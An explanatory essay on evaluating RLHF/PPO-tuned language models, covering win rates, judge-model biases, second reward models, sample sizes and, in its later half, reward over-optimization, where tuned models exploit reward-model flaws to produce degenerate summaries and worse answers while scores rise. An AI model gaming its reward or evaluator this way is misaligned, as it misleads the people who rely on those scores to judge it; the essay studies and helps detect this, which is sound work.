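Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, give an example of average reward rising while accuracy falls, with no training involved. They drew N responses to each grade-school math problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The average score of the kept responses has to rise with N, because drawing more responses can't lower the highest score. For all three language models in their main example, accuracy rose at first and then fell.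 The score kept rising after accuracy peaked, so nobody could have located the peak from the score alone.

### Is win rate the only evaluation that preference data supports?

Zhang and Ranganath argue that it is, in a broad sense of "win rate" that includes average reward. They start from preference data, which consists of prompts, pairs of responses, and a label for the preferred response in each pair. An evaluation takes a model, an opponent, a set of prompts and a source of preferences, and returns one number. They require it to meet two conditions.

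1. **Preference-consistency.** If there is only one prompt and each model always gives the same response to it, the number must be h(p). Here p is the probability that the model's response beats the opponent's, and h is any function that always increases with p.
2. **Prevalence-consistency.** If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its evaluation must be 70% of A's plus 30% of B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

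The proof follows from taking things apart. Any model is a mixture of fixed responses, and any prompt set is a mixture of single prompts. The second condition therefore splits the evaluation into single cases weighted by how often they occur, and the first condition gives the value of each case. The only possible evaluations have this form:

E[h(P(y preferred to y₀ | x))]

The average is over prompts x, the model's responses y and the opponent's responses y₀. If h leaves p unchanged, it is the ordinary win rate. Accuracy at ranking a fixed set of response pairs does not meet the second condition, because the tuned model may almost never write those responses.

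Average reward comes from another choice of h, the logit h(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability into log odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that y is preferred to y₀ are r(x, y) − r(x, y₀). Averaging these differences gives the tuned model's mean reward minus the opponent's. The +0.5 and 58% in the ten-prompt example are therefore two evaluations from the same family.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer one choice of h over another, and in the last row of the table, that choice determines whether the model counts as improved. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry the same model scores best on all these evaluations, the one that writes only the highest-reward responses. Real tuned models fall short of that, partly because the KL penalty keeps them closer to the original model, so the choice of h still matters.

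A clear advantage of the ordinary win rate is that judges can measure it directly without assuming Bradley–Terry, which is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time. When real preferences don't fit this pattern, average reward no longer summarizes them exactly, but a win rate still describes what the judges chose.

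The second condition is open to objection because it rules out measures of some things that developers care about. If two models each write a different story over and over, a mixture of them is more varied than either, so a measure of variety can't satisfy the condition. No evaluation in the family can therefore detect the loss of variety after PPO. Nor can any of them score a model by its worst 5% of responses, which a developer might want to do.

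Win rates also depend on the opponent. Suppose that on every prompt the starting model's reward is 0 and the tuned model's is 1. Against an opponent with a reward of 0.5, their predicted win rates are 38% and 62%. Against an opponent with a reward of 5, they are 0.7% and 1.8%, so the improvement nearly disappears even though the difference in average reward is still 1. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found the same effect with real models when they ranked 22 of them by win rate against each possible opponent. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the least informative opponent because it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. They advise using a natural baseline where there is one, and in a before-and-after comparison that is the starting model.

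A more serious objection is that a win doesn't show how much better the winning response was. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100 on their scale. The other has slightly better style on the remaining two, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three prompts, but almost anyone would choose the first model. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model developers would prefer.

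Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the reward gap between two responses measures how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two gaps would be about equally large. Average reward therefore gives more weight to improvements that people agree on, which aren't always the important ones.

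Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting different data. They asked five labelers how much they would pay for each improvement, over more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6% to 10% longer per pair. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. However, Lambert reports that Meta used strength of preference in the reward model for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. None of this contradicts Zhang and Ranganath, whose claim concerns preference data alone, but such data may not be enough to choose a model.

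Preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of rewards can represent that, because r(A) would have to be greater than itself. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo judge trios of models and found such inconsistencies on 4% to 8% of the prompts, most often when the models were close in ability. When they averaged over prompts for 20 models and showed the judge each pair in both orders, no circles remained, although rankings still changed with the choice of opponent.

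It takes at least three models to form a circle in which each beats the next, so this can't happen with only a starting model and a tuned model. A series of PPO checkpoints could form such a circle because neighboring checkpoints are likely to be close in ability. Even if each checkpoint beats the one before, the last may not beat the starting model, so developers should compare those two directly.

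## Who or what can judge which response is better?

To compare the starting model with the tuned model directly, someone or something has to pick the better of their two responses to the same prompt. Developers can't use the reward model for this, because PPO trained the tuned model to score higher on it. They can instead use people, judge models (language models that compare responses in place of a person), a second reward model, or tests with known answers.

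| Judge | Cost | Known errors | Independence from the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Highest, in paid hours of reading | Often disagree with each other; can miss what they can't check | Partial if they also labeled the training data, better if they are new |
| Judge model | Low | Influenced by the order of the responses, their length and the judge's own style | Good, unless the same model labeled the training data |
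| Second reward model | Very low once trained, but it takes up preference data | Likely to share the first one's mistakes | Weak |
| Tests with known answers | Low once the test exists | Cover only part of what users ask for | Strong |

### People

The main evidence that PPO can improve responses comes from human judgments. In the comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues mentioned earlier, people preferred the summaries of a PPO-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. For a PPO-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65%, even after adjusting for summary length.

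Human-written references aren't always good, though. On a set of news articles, the same project's labelers rated the quality of the references at an average of 5.5 out of 7, and the first three sentences of each article at 6.2. The researchers examined 20 cases where the gap was especially large and found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The 61% is therefore more useful for comparing one model with another than as proof that a model writes better than people do.

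The tuned models also did better on separate 1-to-7 ratings of coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Every model scored high on coherence, so there was little room to improve it. A summary that included anything that wasn't in the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. The 6.7-billion-parameter tuned model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

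Judges agree less often on harder comparisons. The agreement rates given earlier (77% between labelers and researchers, 73% among researchers) come from comparisons between summaries by one small supervised model. In the main evaluation, labelers agreed with researchers, and with each other, 73% of the time. Agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same tuned model. When the researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that many disagreements came from overlooked details rather than differences in taste. On some of the training data, taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

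Random mistakes by judges make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the tuned model's response is better on 60% of prompts, and a judge identifies the better response 75% of the time. The tuned model then wins 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55% of the comparisons. Mistakes that favor neither model won't make the better model lose on average, but it can lose if judges favor the kind of response the other model gives.

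The InstructGPT evaluation is closer to a direct before-and-after test. Ouyang and colleagues compared their 175-billion-parameter models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time (95% confidence interval ±2 points) over the supervised model that PPO started from, and 85% of the time over the original GPT-3.

Most of the labelers in that evaluation had also supplied the training data, so the reward model had learned their tastes. As a check, the researchers hired a second group who had produced none of the data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. PPO is therefore unlikely to have only fitted the model to the original labelers' tastes, though both groups came from the same hiring companies.

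InstructGPT was better in some respects but not all. On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, though that difference includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as PPO. In a separate test of toxic language, people rated the supervised model's responses the least toxic but liked them least overall. The researchers suspected that those responses were very short or broken. People can therefore prefer a model's responses overall even when they are worse in one respect, so it helps to ask about the important qualities separately.

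### Judge models

A judge model reads the prompt, both responses and some instructions, then picks the better response. It costs much less than a human judge, so developers can rerun the comparison at every checkpoint. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used a judge model when they repeated Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with open models. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two summaries better covered the post's most important points without irrelevant detail, and randomized the order of the summaries. Win rates against the reference summaries rose with model size, and the best of the tuned models, with 6.9 billion parameters, won nearly 80% of the time.

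Two of their smallest models show why an independent judge is needed. Both ended training with higher total reward than the other models of that size, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. When the researchers read the samples, they found long strings of words without spaces between them.

Hugging Face reports another replication in the documentation for its TRL library. It tuned a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO, and GPT-4o mini preferred the tuned model's summaries 64.7% of the time and the starting model's 33.0% of the time. The documentation doesn't say what each model's summaries were compared with, but it was almost certainly the reference summaries, because the code and starting models come from Huang and colleagues' work. The gain is large given that reward models of this size matched human choices on only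 about 63% of validation pairs in Huang and colleagues' tests.

It is tempting to turn these two figures into a direct comparison. A 64.7% win rate means odds of about 1.83 to 1, and a 33.0% win rate means odds of about 0.49 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we get the tuned model's odds against the starting model by dividing one by the other:

1.83 / 0.49 ≈ 3.7, which is a win rate of 3.7 / (3.7 + 1) ≈ 79%

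But this is inferred from an assumption, because the judge compared each model with the references, not with the other model. We can check the same kind of inference with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Against the supervised baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. Under Bradley–Terry, InstructGPT should therefore beat the FLAN model in about 87% of comparisons and the T0 model in about 88%. In direct comparisons, it beat them 78% and 79% of the time, each plus or minus 4 points.

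The formula overestimated the win rate by about 9 points in both cases. This may be because labelers sometimes choose carelessly even when the difference is large, which keeps very high win rates down. The true win rate for TRL's models could also be well below 79%. Asking the judge to compare the two models' summaries directly would be an easy way to find out.

#### Agreement with people

In an early and often repeated result, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that people agreed with each other about as often, but that the result doesn't establish reliability in every domain.

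Later results on programming are much less encouraging. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 automated judges on choices that developers had made while working. They showed the judges each pair of options in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. The best judge for each kind of task matched the developers on 68% of code completions, 67% of chat responses and 56% of requested edits, where guessing would give 50%. If verdicts that changed with the order are counted as wrong, the score of the best judge on completions, Claude Sonnet 4, drops from 68% to 56%.

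Some of these choices were hard for anyone else to predict. Panels of human annotators matched the original developer on 83% of completions, 70% of chat responses and 67% of edits. Each figure comes from only 30 examples, so the margins of error are 13 to 17 points, and it's unclear how far the judges fall short of people on chat and edits. On completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to its clarity. A judge's good score on general chat may not carry over to a specialized task, so an evaluator with such a task should collect a few hundred human verdicts on it and measure the judge's agreement with them.

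#### Order effects

Many judge models are influenced by which response comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gave judge models each pair of responses in both orders and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges. Those models repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts.

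The order of the responses can still change the verdicts of strong judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in responses, swapping the order changed between 12% and 47% of the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, depending on which quality they were judging. A judge can show little bias toward either position on average and still give unreliable individual verdicts, because switches toward the first response on some pairs cancel out switches toward the second on others.

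A judge's position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in *Reliability without Validity*, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred the second response when judging summaries. Of the 908 pairs on which the order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 and whichever came first both times on one. GPT-4o mini, the judge in TRL's replication, also favored the second summary, though less strongly.

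The order of two responses matters most when they are about equally good, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found with texts that teachers had compared for readability. Neighboring PPO checkpoints are likely to produce many such pairs.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only when the judge picks the same response both times, and otherwise records a tie. This removes any advantage from position, but it can discard a lot of information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of older open models as judges, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

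Random noise alone can't produce a disagreement rate above 50%. If a judge picks a given response with probability q regardless of its position, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.5. So these judges were often choosing by position. Once more than half the pairs have become ties, a real difference between two models will look much smaller, so using a more consistent judge is better than relying on the correction.

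#### Preference for a familiar style

Judge models also tend to favor responses from their own model family. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may pick its own responses because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines the bias as how much more often a judge picks its own inferior response than a similarly inferior one from another model.

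Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by having different judges compare the same responses. Responses from each of the four families got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. A simpler calculation on the same data made the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge unbiased, mostly because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's were the worst.

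Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. On average, a judge gave each token in its own family's responses about twice the probability it gave to tokens in other families' responses. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also reports that response style influences how strongly a judge favors its own responses.

A judge's bias toward a particular model family is usually a smaller problem in a before-and-after comparison, because both responses come from versions of the same model. The bias matters more if PPO moved the tuned model toward the judge's own style. This could easily happen when the judge, or a close relative, labeled the comparisons that trained the reward model, as in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments. The tuned model would then score well partly because it had been trained to match that judge's preferences.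 A judge from a different family is a better choice, and the responses it sees should not be labeled with the model that produced them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias verdicts in either direction.

### A second reward model

Another way to find gains that are specific to the training reward is to score the responses with a reward model that PPO never used. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early study of a chat assistant at Anthropic. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. PPO used only the first model, and they scored the responses with the second throughout training.

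The two scores agreed closely at first, but later the second reward model's scores fell behind. The gap suggests that part of the later gain in reward came from quirks of the first reward model. A developer can watch for such a gap during training with almost no extra computation, since scoring a response takes only one pass through the second model. Splitting the data leaves less to train each reward model, but this may lower accuracy only slightly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward models' accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

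Agreement between the two scores is much weaker evidence than a gap between them. Bai and colleagues warn that their two reward models may fail in the same ways. Both learned from comparisons made by the same pool of workers, who judged responses from similar models under the same instructions. If those workers tended to favor a confident tone, both reward models would probably learn to favor it too, and their scores would rise together. Using separate data guards against errors that come from which comparisons each model happened to be trained on, but not against mistakes the workers made throughout.

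Bai and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the assistant from different points in training. The workers' preferences confirmed that the assistant had improved substantially, but not by the amount the reward models predicted. A second reward model works best as an early warning, with people or a judge model confirming the result.

### Tests with known answers

For math, code and multiple-choice questions, a program can check the answer. These checks don't depend on the labelers' tastes, so they can reveal a decline that raters would miss.

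In the best-known example, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks after PPO training on customers' prompts. Its scores fell in reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense completion (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of ability in exchange for better instruction following an "alignment tax".

Their remedy was to add ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data to the PPO stage. In the version they call PPO-ptx, training maximizes the usual penalized reward plus another term:

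γ · E[log π(x)]

Here x is a piece of pretraining text, π(x) is the probability the tuned model assigns to it, E is the average over such texts, and γ sets how much the term counts. Adding this term reduced the drops in score on all the benchmarks and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on the other three. Labelers liked its responses about as much as before. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

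These declines don't always happen. Bai and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on general knowledge, common sense and reading. Training on human preferences tended to improve the large models and harm the small ones.

The same pattern appeared in programming, even though the preference data contained hardly any code. The comparison of the largest models used the best temperature and sampling settings found for each. The tuned model solved more problems than the starting model, whether each had one attempt per problem or 100. The gain was modest, though, and prompting the starting model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than tuning. When the prompts contained buggy code, the tuned model was no better than the starting model.

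The format of a test can also distort the result. Some tests compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed continuations, and PPO may make all of these unlikely. When Bai and colleagues tried to measure gender bias with openings such as "The CEO was a", their tuned models were more than ten times less likely than the untuned ones to continue with a gendered word, so the measurement would have been mostly noise. Letting the model answer freely and then checking the answer avoids this problem.

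Checking a response's overlap with a reference text is much less reliable than checking it against a known answer. ROUGE, a traditional score for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between supervised models' summaries, but on only about 50% of comparisons between tuned models' summaries, which is no better than guessing. Labelers also clearly preferred the tuned models' summaries to the supervised models', although the tuned models had slightly lower ROUGE scores.

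Benchmarks cover only part of what people want from an assistant. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of InstructGPT's prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The models trained on FLAN and T0 were trained on many tasks that benchmarks can test, but labelers preferred the supervised baseline to both. Stable benchmark scores after PPO show that the model kept particular abilities, but not that its advice or stories improved.

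### How many comparisons are enough?

A win rate is an estimate, and with few comparisons it can be far off. If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The true win rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured rate. Suppose the tuned model wins 13 of 20 comparisons, or 65%. The standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 86%. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 26% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.26). Winning 325 of 500 is also 65%, but the standard error is then about 2 points, and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation.

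It is better to choose the number of comparisons beforehand, based on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p, the approximate number is:

n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. An unreliable judge has this effect when its random mistakes pull the observed win rate toward 50%. In the earlier example, they turned a true 60% into an observed 55%, which raises the number of comparisons needed from about 190 to 780.

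Evaluators should decide how to count ties before they see the results. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the tuned model wins 45, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 45% if ties count as failures to win, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 56% if ties are left out. Counting ties as half wins is usually clearest because the two models' rates then add up to 100%. With half wins, the standard error formula above slightly overstates the uncertainty, giving 5.0 percentage points instead of 4.4. The report should give the number of wins, losses and ties whichever rule it uses.

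Comparisons on the same prompt aren't fully independent. If the tuned model answers one cooking question well, it will probably win most comparisons on that question. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from a single prompt were so strongly correlated that treating them as separate data points made their reward model overfit. A standard correction divides the number of comparisons by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results on the same prompt. With 200 prompts, four comparisons each and a correlation of 0.5, the 800 comparisons provide about as much information as 320 independent ones.

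A simple way to avoid the error is to average the results for each prompt first, then calculate the standard error across the 200 averages. Awuni and colleagues used a related method, the clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole prompts at random and recalculates the result each time. Both methods also work when every response from one model is compared with every response from the other, so that the same text appears in several pairs. New prompts usually add more information than extra responses to old ones, but extra responses are still needed to measure variety.

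These calculations don't account for chance differences between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained each size of model four times with different random seeds, and the two that ended below 20% were both among the four smallest models. A developer who had trained only one of those two could have measured its win rate very precisely and still learned little about how PPO usually performs at that size. A precise measurement of one model is enough to decide whether to release it, but a claim about the training method needs several runs.

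## When does more reward make responses worse?

Reward and quality usually rise together at the start of PPO. If training goes on long enough, quality can level off and then fall while the reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimization. To find where quality starts to fall, researchers need several versions of the tuned model that earn different rewards, and a judge that PPO hasn't optimized against.

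### People's verdicts on over-optimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues ran this test with human judges. They trained summarization models against one of their earlier reward models, using different KL penalty coefficients to vary the degree of optimization. Labelers compared each model's summaries with the human-written references.

Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, people's preference for them fell short of what the reward model predicted, then declined. Eventually, summaries with higher reward tended to be the ones people liked less.

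The researchers published samples from a model with a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, far outside the normal range. Three other models they trained with the same reward model ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19, and the project's two final models ended at 14 and 18. Over a 48-token summary, roughly the longest the task allowed, a KL divergence of 19 means the tuned model was typically about 1.5 times as likely as the starting model to write each token. At 250, it was about 180 times as likely.

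The over-optimized summaries are easy to recognize as bad. In the human-written summary of one post, a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight published samples contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", and the words "dumbass" and "pls". Another post is about people who keep asking about the poster's scars, but its summary is a request for help in changing this "behavior of mine", as though the poster were the one asking.

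Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post, which may explain their high scores. Each part of the template resembles something a good summary of an advice post does, such as naming the conflict, giving its consequences and asking for help. The reward model had probably learned to reward those things, but its training data would have contained little or no text that crammed them together like this.

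Rewards that aren't learned can also fail when optimized too hard. The same researchers optimized ROUGE, the word-overlap score, by sampling many summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one. People's preference for the resulting summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with the learned reward models.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Tracing the whole curve for many reward models would take a huge number of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the labelers. They called it the gold reward model, and they called the smaller reward models that learned from it proxies. The experiment had five steps:

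1. A GPT-3 model with supervised fine-tuning wrote pairs of responses to the kinds of prompts used for InstructGPT.
2. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, scored both responses. The researchers marked the one with the higher score as preferred, without adding any noise. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back 10% for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on these comparisons.
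4. PPO tuned a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, to raise a proxy's score. The KL penalty was zero in all but one set of runs.
5. The gold model scored the tuned model's responses at many points in training, but PPO never used those scores.

Afterward, the researchers shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

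The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For PPO, a simple formula fitted the gold curves well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

R(d) is the average gold score, KL is the KL divergence from the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the results. (This β is different from the KL penalty coefficient, also written β in earlier formulas.) A larger α means larger gains, and a larger β means the gains run out sooner.

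The peak is where the slope is zero:

dR/dd = α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1 and d = e^(α/β − 1)

At the peak, α − β log d equals β, so the height of the peak is βd. The gold score returns to its starting level when α − β log d reaches zero, at d = e^(α/β). Whatever the values of α and β, this distance is e times the distance at the peak, and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large.

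Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.3 (illustrative values, not fitted ones). The gold score then peaks at about 1.6, where d ≈ 5.3 and the KL divergence is about 28. By a KL divergence of about 207, the gold score has fallen back to where it started.

| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 14 | 28 | 50 | 100 | 207 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 0 | −0.45 |

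The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Between 14 and 50, the model keeps about 95% of the best possible gain, so stopping a little early or late makes little difference. Training much longer can leave the model worse than it was before PPO.

The formula can't be right for the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope, but it predicted the later part of the curve substantially less well. They had no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, although it eventually seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d.

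### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the amount of data and the language model fixed. A single value of α worked for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. A small change in β can have a large effect because the ratio α/β is in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 28 to about 81 and raises its height from 1.6 to 2.3.

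More preference data also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but reusing the same comparisons four times didn't help.

A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from PPO than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it was better to begin with, but it didn't exploit the reward model any faster. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

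Developers use a KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimization. Gao and colleagues repeated PPO with several penalty coefficients and plotted the gold score against KL divergence. Surprisingly, all the runs followed the same curve, so a stronger penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, as stopping the run early would have done.

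At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold score, so the reward overstated the improvement by more. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), which were mostly PPO's defaults. With other settings, the penalty might do more than early stopping.

A KL divergence that is safe for one training method may not be for another. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They chose a separate formula for it, R(d) = d(α − βd), after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Even 60,000 draws correspond to a KL divergence of only about 10. PPO needed a much larger divergence both to improve the responses and to over-optimize them.

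The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy's score. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who considered summaries from PPO and best-of-n about equally good at the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

### Why gains shrink, and why they reverse

Part of any gain in reward comes from selecting on noise. Suppose a response's reward is its true quality plus a random error. The responses with the highest rewards tend to be better than average, but they also tend to have lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in quality is:

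gain in reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the reward model's errors have half the variance of quality, two-thirds of the gain in score is a gain in quality, so responses that score 3 points above average are on average 2 points better.

This makes the improvement smaller than the increase in reward, but it can't make the responses worse. The fraction is always positive, so a higher reward still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed errors and, approximately, for errors confined to a very small range. Since their gold scores did fall, either the errors didn't meet these assumptions or something besides noise contributed.

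They think the main cause was a reward model that gave wrong scores to the unfamiliar responses that PPO makes more common. A feature that was correlated with quality in the training data may no longer be when responses have much more of that feature. Their example is length, which the next section covers. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also explain that strong optimization leads to kinds of responses that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and that superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

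#### An example with three responses

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows how one rare mistake can be enough. A model has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The reward model seems good when we test it on the starting model's responses. Its scores correlate at about 0.88 with true acceptability, and it correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different responses. Its only error is to rank C first when C should be last, and the starting model hardly ever produces C.

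We can use the earlier formula for the ideal tuned model, π*, to work out what happens at each strength of KL penalty. The first and last rows of the next table come from Gans, and the rows between them come from the formula.

| KL penalty coefficient | Probability of C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
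| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Acceptability rises at first because the model mostly replaces B with A. Once B has almost disappeared, the model can raise the reward further only by replacing A with C. Acceptability then falls by more than half as the reward rises by the last 0.02. The reward model has the same flaw in every row, but the flaw does little harm while C is rare.

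The same example shows how individual PPO updates go wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that PPO compares each reward with the model's current average. The average starts at 0.552, so PPO correctly encourages A and discourages B. It also mistakenly encourages C, but C makes up only 2% of the samples. Once the average passes 0.62, A's reward is below average, so PPO begins to discourage the best response if we ignore the KL penalty.

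Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose that such errors, which they call flipped advantage signs, are often the cause of over-optimization. They reduced the influence of responses for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of the update. They tested this on Reddit summaries and general instructions, using a relative of GRPO for training. Judged by a gold reward model, their method had the highest win rate in most settings. This supports their explanation, but the change could also have helped for other reasons, such as making the updates more cautious overall.

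### How well can a gold reward model stand in for people?

Learning from a limited set of labels is enough to cause over-optimization, even if the labels are perfectly consistent. Gao and colleagues showed this with a gold reward model, whose scores were correct by definition. Their proxies still failed to reproduce those scores far from their training data. The human results for summaries have the same rise and fall, which makes it more plausible that the pattern also holds for real preferences.

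The numbers are much less likely to carry over. Human labelers disagree with one another, while the gold model's choices were always consistent. The gold and proxy models were also similar, since they all used the GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, so the synthetic setting may not match the real one. A mistake shared by the gold and proxy models would not lower the gold score, even if people would have noticed it.

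In one example from the paper, best-of-n picked the answer with the highest proxy score to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the pick was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that damages vehicles. This had a gold score of 0.55, although nearly everyone would prefer "A sponge". The gold score can be erratic on a single question, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

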